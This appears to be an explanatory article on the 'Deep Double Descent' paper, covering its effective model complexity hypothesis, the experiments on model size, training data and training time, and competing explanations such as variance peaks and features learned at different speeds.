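# "Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) and the effective model complexity hypothesis

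## The puzzle the paper addressed and its definition of effective model complexity

*Deep Double Descent* is a machine-learning paper by Preetum Nakkiran, Gal Kaplun, Yamini Bansal, Tristan Yang and Boaz Barak of Harvard University and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They posted it in December 2019 and presented it at the ICLR conference the following year. They found that test error, the share of new examples that a trained model gets wrong, can fall, rise and fall again as a neural network gets larger or trains for longer. They also found that more training data sometimes makes a network worse. They proposed that a single quantity, effective model complexity, accounts for all of these effects.

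### The classical curve and the second descent

In classical statistics, a model's designer can influence two parts of its test error. Bias is error from a model too simple to express the pattern in the data, and variance is error from a model so flexible that its predictions depend heavily on which examples it was trained on. Greater complexity lowers bias and raises variance, so test error plotted against complexity should form a U, and past the bottom of the U, larger models should perform worse.

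In a blog post about the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues describe the textbook case of fitting polynomials to noisy samples from a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic does well. Higher-degree polynomials do steadily worse, and by the time they can pass through every noisy point, their predictions are terrible.

In deep learning, larger networks kept doing better on new images, although the classical account predicted that they would overfit. AlexNet, an early image classifier, had 60 million parameters for 1.2 million training images (Lafon and Thomas, 2021, *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*). In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks of this kind can fit even random labels. On the classical account, a model with that much capacity should be far up the right side of the U, where test error is high.

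Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that the U is only the left half of a longer curve. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where a model can just fit its whole training set, and then falls again. They named this shape double descent. Their cleanest example was a random features model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and keeps the first layer's random weights fixed. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell until it was below the lowest point of the U.

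Their explanation is that beyond the threshold many functions pass through all the data, and training finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. Adding features enlarges the set of functions that fit, so the one found is smoother. Similarly, a degree-1,000 polynomial fitted by gradient descent follows the true cubic quite closely. This depends on the set-up, however. A reader of the blog post pointed out that rescaling the basis polynomials makes the very high-degree fit go wrong too. The authors reran it and agreed, adding that the errors were narrow spikes on a fairly smooth curve, with far lower test error than at the peak.

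Belkin and colleagues measured capacity in parameters, which worked less neatly outside the random-feature case. A network that sorts examples into K classes has K outputs to fit per example, and its threshold came at about n × K parameters for n examples, or 40,000 for 4,000 digits in ten classes. For random forests, which average many decision trees, they had to build the capacity axis in two parts, first growing one tree and then adding more. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) points out a flaw in their network experiment. They started each network below the threshold from the weights of the next smaller one, but started those above it from random weights. On the digits, the second descent begins exactly at that switch, so it may be an artefact. Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs,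 and still saw error descend twice as the network widened.

Double descent was known before 2018. Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it experimentally in linear classifiers in 1989, Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990, and Duin showed similar curves on real data in 2000. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) cited this work in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* to correct Belkin and colleagues' suggestion that earlier researchers had overlooked the phenomenon. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Opper's later work, Advani and Saxe (2017), Spigler and colleagues (2018) and Geiger and colleagues (2019). Spigler and Geiger co-wrote work that likens the threshold in neural networks to jamming, the point at which loosely packed particles lock into a rigid mass.

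Nakkiran and colleagues added evidence from modern architectures, including the transformers used for translation, and replaced the parameter count on the horizontal axis with a quantity that also depends on how the network trains. In an earlier 2019 paper, Nakkiran, Kaplun, Yang, Barak and others had suggested that longer training amounts to more complexity.

### Effective model complexity

Call T the training procedure: everything that turns a set of labelled examples into a finished model. This covers the architecture, the optimizer, the number of steps, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as crops and mirror images) and regularization (penalties that discourage too close a fit). Call D the distribution from which the examples come, labels included. The effective model complexity, or EMC, of T is then

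EMC = max { n : E[ Error_S(T(S)) ] ≤ ε }

It is easiest to read this from the inside out. Draw a set S of n samples from D and run the procedure on it, which yields a model, T(S). Count the share of S that this model gets wrong; that share is the training error. The E averages it over many draws of S, so that one lucky draw does not settle the matter. The tolerance ε fixes how much training error still counts as a fit, and the authors set it at 0.1 as a heuristic. EMC is the largest n that passes. (For translation models they put a different error in the formula, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token.)

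In a hypothetical experiment, someone trains the same network in the same way on training sets of four different sizes, several times per size, and averages the training error for each size.

| Training samples | Average training error (invented) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.07 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.18 |

With ε = 0.1, the EMC is 30,000, the largest of these sizes at which average training error stays within the tolerance. A finer grid of sizes might give a slightly higher value. With ε = 0.05, the EMC would be 10,000.

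The generalized double descent hypothesis compares EMC with n, the number of samples the procedure actually trains on. For any natural data distribution and any procedure based on neural networks, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture the following:

- If EMC is sufficiently smaller than n (the under-parameterized regime), any change to the procedure that raises EMC lowers test error.
- If EMC is sufficiently larger than n (the over-parameterized regime), any change that raises EMC again lowers test error.
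- If EMC is close to n (the critical regime), a change that raises EMC may lower test error or raise it.

The invented procedure has an EMC of 30,000, so it is over-parameterized on 5,000 samples, where its EMC is six times n. It is in the critical regime on 30,000 samples and under-parameterized on 50,000, provided that 30,000 counts as "sufficiently" smaller than 50,000. The network has the same number of parameters in all three cases, so "over-parameterized" here describes a procedure and a dataset together. Training for more steps raises EMC, so the same hypothesis also covers training time.

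Nakkiran et al. explain why models do badly near the threshold with what they present as an intuition. A model that can only just fit the training data has effectively one way to do so, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere else. With more capacity than that, many models fit the data, and gradient descent somehow finds a good one. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, offer some support. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced at random. The test loss of individual networks peaked near the threshold, but they saw no pronounced peak when they averaged the predictions of several networks sampled with deliberately noisy training. This fits the idea that individual solutions near the threshold are fragile, although Cheng and Spiegel regard the EMC account itself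 as descriptive and hard to prove or test directly.

### Why older measures cannot locate the peak

Learning theory already had measures of complexity. The VC dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way; for linear classifiers on d features, it is at most d + 1. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Neither depends on the true labels or the training procedure, so Nakkiran and colleagues argue that neither can predict where the peak in test error falls.

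In the "Deep Double Descent" experiments, corrupting some of the training labels moves the peak to larger networks, even though the architecture and images, and therefore both classical measures, stay the same. Adding data augmentation also moves the peak. Training a single network for longer can make its test error rise and then fall, although the class of models doesn't change. EMC changes in all three cases, so it is a better guide to the peak's position, but it doesn't estimate the peak's height.

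In the random-feature model, EMC can be calculated without an experiment. Only the output weights are trained, so fitting n samples with d features means solving n linear equations in d unknowns. This is possible in general up to n = d, so EMC equals d. Nakkiran and colleagues varied n and d on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and found that test error peaked along the line n = d. Belkin's rule that the peak occurs where the number of features equals the number of samples is thus a special case of the EMC hypothesis.

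### How much the hypothesis rules out

Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They say that they have no principled way to choose ε and no formal definition of "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and that they do not fully understand what determines the width of the critical regime.

The choice of ε can greatly change a model's EMC. If 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a model that learned the true pattern perfectly and memorised none of the wrong labels would have a training error of 0.05. With ε = 0.1, it would meet the threshold at any sample size, so its EMC would be infinite even though it never fits the whole training set. This problem goes away at 15% or 20% noise, levels common in the paper's experiments, because a model must then memorise some wrong labels to get its training error under 0.1.

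A more serious gap is that the hypothesis doesn't specify how wide the critical regime is. Test error may rise or fall inside that regime, so no result there can contradict the hypothesis, and a defender could explain away any awkward rise in test error by placing it in the regime after the fact. The regime may also have to be wide. "Deep Double Descent" says in its introduction that test error in the under-parameterized regime follows the classical U, which has a rising arm, but its formal hypothesis has test error only falling there. Both can be true only if the whole rising arm belongs to the critical regime. In the polynomial example, that arm would stretch from just above degree three to the number of samples.

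The claim about location is much easier to test. OpenAI's summary reports that in every case the team observed, changes that moved the interpolation threshold also moved the error peak. A later study of arithmetic tasks with label noise, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), similarly found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the threshold and the second descent towards larger models. Testing the claim also doesn't require calculating EMC, because a run whose training error is only just within the tolerance is at the threshold, whatever its EMC would be on other data.

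The over-parameterized clause is the most open to objection. Taken literally, it implies that any change that raises EMC will lower test error, including removing weight decay or data augmentation. Yet practitioners add both to large networks because they often lower test error. Perhaps Nakkiran et al. had a narrower set of changes in mind, but the hypothesis does not specify one.

Linear models also give reason to doubt that test error keeps falling as models grow past the threshold. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in the related-work section of *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, note that test error in such models reaches its minimum at a finite ratio of features to samples. Past that ratio, adding features without adding data makes test error rise again. In the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), any improvement beyond the threshold likewise depends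 on the signal-to-noise ratio. These results don't refute a hypothesis about neural networks. In the simplest linear models, the true rule also involves every feature, so adding features changes the task, whereas widening a network on a fixed set of images does not. But Nakkiran and colleagues use linear models to explain the peak, and it would be odd to trust the analogy at the threshold and drop it for larger models. The claim that larger models do better past the threshold is best read as a summary of the sizes they tried.

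### Measuring it

Nakkiran and colleagues used training error to locate the threshold in their network experiments. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured EMC directly. They trained a network on a small number of samples, and if it reached 100% training accuracy, they started again from fresh random weights on a larger, newly drawn set. They repeated this until the network fell short of 100%, and retried each failure with three more random seeds. They took the size of the largest set the network fitted perfectly as its EMC. Requiring 100% accuracy is stricter than ε = 0.1, though relaxing the requirement to 98% made no significant difference.

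A network can also fail because its training stopped too soon. To rule this out, the team required every run to reach a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient had to be close to zero, and the average loss had to stop falling for ten epochs (passes through the training set). They also checked the curvature of the loss to rule out saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. These checks make the measurements comparable across architectures, but the resulting quantity doesn't account for training time. "Deep Double Descent" includes training time in its definition of EMC, so a procedure that stops after ten epochs has its own EMC.

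The networks often fitted far fewer samples than they had parameters, so parameter count is a poor guide to the threshold. On a synthetic collection of 20 million images in ten classes, networks fitted many more correctly labelled samples than randomly labelled ones, and convolutional networks fitted more correctly labelled samples than they had parameters. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network on small batches, fitted more correctly labelled data than gradient descent on the full set, but this advantage vanished with random labels. The number of samples a network can fit therefore depends on both the labels and the training procedure, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity.

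Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also computed how much a network's EMC grew when correct labels replaced random ones. Networks with larger growth tended to have a smaller gap between performance on training data and new data, with correlations of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for plain fully connected ones. However, they were studying what determines EMC and did not test whether raising it lowers test error on either side of the threshold.

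The method's compute and data requirements limit its use. The experiments took about 3,000 GPU hours, and the team generated the synthetic images because existing datasets were too small. Allerbo and Schön object that EMC is often impossible to calculate in practice, especially for over-parameterized models, where one has to keep adding training data until the model can no longer fit it.

More recent work measures capacity in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on random strings, which can only be memorized, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. On both random strings and real text, double descent began when the information in the dataset exceeded that capacity. This is close to the EMC picture, though the unit and the kind of model differ. The constant does not seem to be universal. *How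 Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of very small transformers, also on random data, and treats its measured maxima as storage achieved, not as an upper limit. Neither figure converts directly into an EMC, because the number of samples a network can fit still depends on the labels. A network that has learned most of a pattern needs few extra bits for a correctly labelled image and many more for a mislabelled one.

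## Experiments on model size and on the amount of data

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their hypothesis by varying network size or the number of training samples and recording where test error peaked.

### Networks and training

The image experiments used two families of networks, both trained to sort small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10 or the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The first consisted of versions of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. Their four successive blocks had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, where k = 64 gives the standard model. The second consisted of plain five-layer convolutional networks (CNNs), with four convolutional layers widened in the same pattern and one fully connected layer. At k = 64, the CNN has about 1.56 million parameters and can classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

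For translation, the team trained six-layer transformers and varied the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or part of one). The data were 160,000 sentences from IWSLT'14 (German–English TED talks) and a sample of 200,000 sentences from WMT'14 (English–French).

The image networks trained for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer or for 500,000 steps with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is about 1,280 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The transformers trained for 80,000 steps. By default, the team used neither weight decay nor dropout, which disables random units during training, so the main results describe networks trained to completion without these common protections against overfitting.

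The team added label noise by giving a fixed share of the training images a random wrong label, once, before training began. Augmented copies of an image kept its wrong label. Apart from the paper's opening figure, the plots show test error measured against the correct labels.

### Where the peak appears

The summary table in the paper's appendix records whether test error peaked as the networks grew. The table below condenses it.

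| Data and network | No added noise | 10–20% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam, augmentation | No peak | Peak |
| CIFAR-10, CNN, SGD, with or without augmentation | No peak | Peak |
| CIFAR-10, CNN, Adam, no augmentation | Peak | Not listed |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam, augmentation | Peak | Peak |
| CIFAR-100, CNN, SGD, no augmentation | Peak | Not listed |
| IWSLT'14 and WMT'14, transformers, Adam | Peak | Not listed |

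In most of the clean CIFAR-10 settings without a peak, test error plateaued around the interpolation threshold and then fell again. The plateau grew into a peak as the team added label noise, and 5% was enough for the ResNets. The one clean CIFAR-10 setting with a peak differs from a setting without one only in its optimizer and length of training, so the peak depends on how a network trains as well as on the data. OpenAI describes the peaks that do appear on clean data as small and easy to miss.

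The position of the peak is the better test of the hypothesis. As EMC predicts, adding training samples moved the peak towards larger models, just as label noise and augmentation did. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same shift in diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise.

Varying the weight decay of a fixed-size ResNet18 produced a similar double descent, with weaker decay acting like a larger model. A plurality vote among five ResNets, each trained with its own random draw of label noise, reduced test error most near the interpolation threshold.

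### When more data hurts

Adding training samples generally lowers the curve of test error against model size, but it also shifts the peak to the right, because fitting the larger training set takes a larger model. A model that was well past the peak can therefore end up at the peak, and its test error rises if the effect of the shift outweighs the general improvement.

With no label noise added, transformers of some intermediate embedding sizes had a higher test loss when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT'14 than when trained on 4,000. When the team fixed the model and varied the amount of data, both transformers they tried had a range in which more samples raised the loss.

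The CNN results are weaker. On CIFAR-10 with label noise, there was a range of widths where doubling the data did not improve test error, and a range where quadrupling it did not. In those ranges the two effects roughly cancelled, so the extra data did little harm. Well below and well above the threshold, more data helped. Among the paper's neural networks, the claim that more data can hurt therefore rests on translation models trained on small fractions of a modest dataset.

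### A linear case small enough to work by hand

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows the same effect in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model predicts a label as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the training labels contain random errors. If any weights fit the training data exactly, gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest such weights. When the inputs are independent with variance 1, the avoidable part of the test error equals the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones.

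In an example with two inputs, the true weights are (1, 1). The point (−1, 3) should have the label −1 + 3 = 2, but its recorded label is 3. The point (0, 1) should have the label 1, but its recorded label is 0.

Suppose we train the model on only the first point. All weights (a, b) on the line −a + 3b = 3 fit it. The smallest such weights are (−0.3, 0.9), at squared distance 1.3² + 0.1² = 1.7 from the true weights.

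Adding the second point requires b = 0, which leaves only one solution, (−3, 0). Its squared distance from the truth is 4² + 1² = 17, ten times what it was with the first point alone.

The damage is large because the two inputs point in nearly the same direction. The one-point solution predicts 0.9 for the second point, and fitting both points requires lowering that to 0 without changing the first prediction. Only weight changes along the direction (3, 1) leave the first prediction unchanged, and a step of length 1 in that direction changes the second by only about 0.32. The weights therefore have to move about 2.85 to correct a fairly small discrepancy. With correct labels, the two points would determine the weights exactly, as (1, 1), and adding the second point would only help.

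Nakkiran's general formula shows the same trade-off with many inputs. For d inputs, n < d samples, true weights of length 1 and label errors of variance σ², the avoidable test error is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ² · n/(d − n)

The first term shrinks as the number of samples grows, because more samples determine more of the true weights. The second grows without limit as n approaches d. With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives an avoidable error of 0.51 at 500 samples, 0.19 at 900 and 1.0 at 990. More data therefore reduces the error up to about 900 samples, then increases it between 900 and 1,000. Beyond 1,000 the model can no longer fit every label, so the errors in the labels begin to average out, and the avoidable error falls to about 0.01 by 2,000 samples.

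This is the basis for the authors' intuition that a neural network at the threshold has only one way to fit its training set, noise included. Past the threshold, many solutions fit, and the linear model is known to reach the smallest. In OpenAI's summary, the authors write that they do not yet understand why SGD reaches good solutions in deep networks, so the intuition about what happens past the threshold is an analogy with the linear model.

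### The variance account

In the linear example, different label errors would have produced a very different two-point solution. That sensitivity is variance, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured it in real networks. They split the CIFAR-10 training images in half at random, trained a ResNet34 on each half, and compared the predictions on test images. They did this for three random splits, at widths up to four times the standard one. They estimated the variance from the disagreement between the networks, then subtracted it from the total squared error to get the bias.

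Bias fell steadily as the networks widened, which matches classical theory. Variance rose and then fell, although classical theory predicts that it keeps rising. The shape of the total error curve depends on which of the two dominates. On clean CIFAR-10, bias was much larger than variance, so total error fell as width increased. Label noise raised the variance enough that its peak appeared in the total error, producing a double descent curve.

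This explains several of the results above. On CIFAR-10 without label noise, test error plateaus because the hump in variance is too small to outweigh the falling bias. Voting among several networks helps most near the threshold because averaging reduces variance, which is highest there.

The account does not explain why variance falls again after its peak. Yang and colleagues call this the main unexplained mystery and conjecture that regularization is responsible. The account also does not predict where the peak will be, so EMC is still needed for that. In their analysis of a two-layer linear network with far more samples than input dimensions, variance is highest when the number of hidden units is about half the number of input dimensions, which is far below the number of samples.

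### Is it about label noise?

Label noise makes the peak much clearer, but Nakkiran and colleagues think the noise is a proxy for something more general, model mis-specification, which is a mismatch between the true pattern and the patterns the model can express. In their thought experiment, the wrong labels come from a fixed rule that looks random to the network. An ideal classifier that knew the rule would make no additional errors, so strictly there would be no noise, but the network would have just as much trouble and the same peak would appear.

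The peaks on CIFAR-100 and in translation, where the team added no label noise, support the claim that double descent can occur without it. However, real datasets often already contain some bad labels.

Artificial data avoid that problem. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained tiny networks to compress vectors of 10,000 numbers into as few as two hidden units and then reconstruct them. The target is the input, so no label can be wrong. With few training examples the networks memorized each one, and with many they learned a handful of the underlying features. In between, test loss rose as the dataset grew. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the compression, because two units cannot carry all the information and some error is unavoidable. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the pattern, but his transitions came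 at different dataset sizes and his losses between them were far higher. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences.

Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, proved that test error can peak more than once in linear random-feature models, even with perfectly accurate labels. They considered data pooled from two sources that record the same attributes on very different scales, such as two hospitals using different units. With more input dimensions than samples, test error peaks when the number of features equals the number of samples from the larger-scale source, and again when it equals the total number of samples. More sources can add more peaks. Multiple peaks are awkward for any rule based on a single threshold, because for a given tolerance EMC equals the number of samples at only one model size. The theorem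 doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which covers neural networks on natural data, but pooled data are common in practice.

### Early stopping and regularization

Nakkiran and colleagues found that with optimal early stopping, more data always helped in their experiments and the model-size peak in test error usually disappeared. The exception was the ResNets on clean CIFAR-100, whose test error still showed double descent. They argue that the overall pattern fits the hypothesis, because a procedure that stops before fitting the training set has an EMC below the number of samples. They leave open whether more data can ever hurt under early stopping, since they know of no reason why it could not.

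Regularization can also remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the training loss. For independent, equally scaled Gaussian inputs, they proved that with the best λ, expected test error never rises as samples are added. They proved the same for increasing model size when the model is trained on a random projection of the inputs.

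The best λ in the first case is dσ² divided by the squared length of the true weights. In the two-point example with σ² = 1, this gives λ = 1. The penalized solution is about (−0.46, 0.69), and its squared distance from the true weights drops from 17 to 2.2. Fitting the first point alone with the same penalty gives 1.7, so adding the second point still makes the fit slightly worse here. The theorem guarantees improvement only on average over random draws.

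They also trained the five-layer CNNs on clean CIFAR-100 with various amounts of weight decay. With the best value for each width, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew, but no single value worked for all widths. Tuning does not always prevent error from rising, however. They constructed a two-input problem, with noise in only one of the inputs, where even the best-tuned ridge regression does slightly worse on two samples than on one.

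Language models show a similar dependence on tuning. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than one of 600 million parameters, even after the team had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, using values as high as 3.2, loss fell steadily with size. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than the team projected for a single model of any size, which suggests that variance remained a problem even after tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found no single best weight decay. Strong decay lowered the loss when data were scarce relative to compute but raised it when data were plentiful.

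A second descent isn't guaranteed without such tuning, either. In *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, Fraij and Dauncey (2025) trained two kinds of language model on small datasets, one that generates text token by token and one that generates it by diffusion. Neither had a pronounced second descent in test loss, even at sizes far beyond the threshold. This is evidence against the over-parameterized part of the hypothesis, at least for loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the error rate does.

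### Recent tests of whether more data hurts

The broadest recent test, *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), ran more than 20 learning algorithms, mostly conventional ones, with default settings on tabular data at many training-set sizes. On 72 curated datasets, 11.1% of the learning curves got significantly worse at some point as data were added. Only 4.4% showed the rise and recovery characteristic of double descent, and because the significance test allows up to 5% false positives in the worst case, that 4.4% might be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for particular methods. The error of linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, peaked where the number of samples roughly equalled the number of input dimensions, as theory predicts. Simple neural networks also often had learning curves that got worse with more data, but rescaling the inputs to a common mean and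 spread largely fixed this, and some of the peaks came from the way batch size interacted with training-set size. *LCDB 1.1* leaves open whether the problems would persist with proper tuning.

*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) reports a clearer case in hardware. The networks had a fixed number of adjustable parameters, so the experimenters varied the number of training points. Test loss peaked at about 6.4 parameters per point and was much lower with fewer points. Near the peak, the networks' outputs changed so sharply that the networks gave some wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

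More data can also make a model less robust to inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) found that this could happen under strong attacks with methods that fit every training point. A method that did not fit every point kept improving with more data, and in one simulation its error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121 as the sample grew from 80 to 300.

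## Experiments on training time and the dispute over their cause

The experiments on model size compared networks after training had finished. Nakkiran and colleagues also followed individual networks through training and found that test error can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern they call epoch-wise double descent. They discovered it after the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah suggested plotting test error against model size and training time together.

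### Three patterns over training

The main experiment trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, using Adam and data augmentation. In small networks, which could not fit the training set, test error kept falling throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it by the end, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising, so stopping early gave the best results. In large networks, test error fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then fell again.

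The team trained ResNet18s with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, using three learning-rate schedules and several initial learning rates. Double descent appeared reliably with every optimizer and schedule, and the peak moved with the interpolation threshold. With 10% label noise, test error at the end of training could be lower than at the first minimum, so stopping when test error began to rise could produce a worse model.

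Label noise mattered more for epoch-wise double descent than for model-wise double descent. The paper's summary table lists eight settings without added label noise that the team checked for epoch-wise double descent, and none showed it. Every setting they checked with added noise, always at least 10%, did show it. In five of the eight settings without added noise, on CIFAR-100 and in translation, test error still peaked as model size increased, so model-wise double descent can occur without epoch-wise double descent.

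Nakkiran et al. explain the three patterns through EMC, which rises during training. A large network's EMC starts below the number of samples, passes through the critical regime and ends well above it. A medium-sized network finishes training inside the critical regime, and a small one never reaches it.

This explanation does not easily account for the five settings in which test error peaks as model size increases but not as training time increases. If widening a network near the threshold raises test error, EMC does not explain why training it for longer would not do the same. The results do not contradict the hypothesis, however, because it predicts only that raising EMC in the critical regime may increase test error.

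### Learning at different speeds

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) proposes a different cause. It argues that a model learns some things quickly and others slowly, and that the error from each follows its own U-shaped curve. If the curves reach their minima at different times, their sum can fall, rise and fall again.

They worked this out for linear regression with many more samples than input features. Feature i has variance σ_i², a true weight θ_i and a step size η_i, which sets how far gradient descent moves that weight at each step. The labels contain random errors of variance σ², and there are n samples. After t steps from zero, the avoidable part of the test error is approximately the sum over all features of

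U_i(t) = σ_i²θ_i²(1 − η_iσ_i²)^{2t} + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − η_iσ_i²)^t)²

The first term is the part of the true pattern that the model has not yet learned from feature i, and it shrinks during training. The second is the label noise that the model has fitted through that feature, and it grows. The curve reaches its minimum sooner when η_iσ_i² is larger.

One of Heckel and Yilmaz's examples has a fast feature, with θ = 1.5 and σ_i = 1, and a slow one, with θ = 10 and σ_i = 0.15. Both have a step size of 0.05. They are equally important at the start, because σ_i²θ_i² is 2.25 for each, but a training step removes 5% of the remaining gap in the fast feature's weight and only about 0.11% of the gap in the slow one's. The following values use σ²/n = 1 for illustration.

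| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.250 | 2.250 | 4.500 |
| 27 | 0.703 | 2.118 | 2.821 |
| 58 | 0.906 | 1.979 | 2.885 |
| 1,047 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 1.692 |
| End of training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The fast feature's curve reaches its minimum at step 23. After that, the noise the model absorbs through this feature adds more error than further learning removes. From step 27, this curve rises faster than the slow feature's curve falls, so their sum rises. By step 58, the model has almost finished absorbing noise through the fast feature, and the sum falls again as the model learns the slow one. The sum reaches its lowest value near step 1,047, then rises to 2 as the model absorbs noise through the slow feature.

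Learning the two features at the same speed improves the result. Raising the slow feature's step size from 0.05 to about 2.22 makes both curves reach their minimum at step 23. The sum then has a single minimum of about 1.385, compared with 1.692 for the original step sizes.

The middle rise in this example is small and appears only when the labels are very noisy. With 100 samples, σ²/n = 1 means a noise variance of 100, while the two features together contribute a variance of only 4.5. The rise disappears when σ²/n is below about 0.73.

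The example counts against EMC as a general cause because the model's test error descends twice even though it never gets near the interpolation threshold. The model is under-parameterized, with two weights and many more training samples, so it cannot fit the noisy labels however long it trains. Double descent over training is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, although a linear model cannot refute a hypothesis about neural networks. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2024) adds that Baldi and Chauvin observed the pattern in 1991, also without over-parameterization.

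### Changing the speed of layers

Heckel and Yilmaz then looked for the same mechanism in neural networks, where different layers may learn at different speeds. They first trained a two-layer network on data from a linear rule with no label noise. Test error showed double descent when both layers had the same step size and the same scale of starting weights. A much smaller step size for the second layer removed the double descent and lowered the error. Double descent can therefore occur without label noise, although in the linear formula the error rises in the middle only when there is label noise.

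They next trained the five-layer CNN from "Deep Double Descent" on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. To see which layers would learn fastest, they measured how strongly the network's outputs responded to changes in each layer's weights before training. The strongest responses came mostly from the final, fully connected layer. Reducing that layer's step size removed the mid-training rise in test error and lowered the best test error reached during training. Slowing the later half of the layers in a ResNet18 also removed the rise.

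These tests are stronger evidence than the linear example because they change the proposed cause in the networks that Nakkiran and colleagues studied. EMC could still be relevant, since it depends on the training procedure, and changing step sizes changes that procedure. But EMC gave no reason to expect that slowing the last layer would help.

Heckel and Yilmaz also estimated bias and variance in the CNN and found that variance kept rising over training time, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that it rises and then falls as networks get wider. The second descent in time must come from falling bias, which suggests that the network is still learning something useful late in training. The result also suggests that the peaks in model size and training time have different causes, even though the curves look alike.

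### How much label noise it takes

Stephenson and Lee measured how the effect depends on noise and network size. They trained ResNet18s with SGD on CIFAR-10 at four widths (k = 4, 32, 64 and 92) and with label noise from 0 to 10%. For each combination, they averaged the results over ten random seeds. They avoided CIFAR-100 because its original labels contain many more errors and ambiguities, which would have obscured the results at low noise.

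Without added noise, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. In the two wider networks, a small peak began to appear at 2.5% noise, but it was no larger than the ordinary fluctuations in test error. At higher noise levels, these wider networks showed strong double descent.

With enough noise, the second descent no longer brought test error below the first minimum. At the standard width, k = 64, test error was lowest at the end of training when noise was between 2.5% and 5%. For k = 92, this range extended to 7.5%. At 10%, both networks had lower test error at the first minimum, so early stopping was better. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that the second descent reached the lower error at 10%, but they trained their ResNets with Adam. The noise level at which early stopping becomes better therefore probably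 depends on the training set-up.

Stephenson and Lee attribute the effect to features that are informative but slow to learn. In their linear model, label noise affects only the directions in which the inputs vary most, which gradient descent learns first. The model overfits these noisy directions, then improves as it learns the cleaner, slower ones. The calculation reproduces the noise threshold and the point beyond which early stopping outperforms longer training. However, Stephenson and Lee assume that the noise is confined to the fast directions, and random label errors need not be distributed that way.

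Stephenson and Lee's model also retains part of the original explanation, because it produces double descent only when the number of features is close to the number of samples. Heckel and Yilmaz's calculation applies when there are far fewer features than samples. Stephenson and Lee's model predicts that a large enough network should not show double descent at all. They did not observe this predicted absence in ResNet18s, and suggest that their networks may have been too small.

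### Two ways to remove the effect

If slow features cause the second descent, removing them from the data should eliminate it. Stephenson and Lee reduced the training images to their 100 largest principal components, the patterns that accounted for 90% of the variance between images. These mainly showed large-scale features. Epoch-wise double descent disappeared, although the network could still fit the training set. Test error increased, as expected after discarding useful detail, but some of the increase may come from the mismatch between the reduced training images and the unmodified test images.

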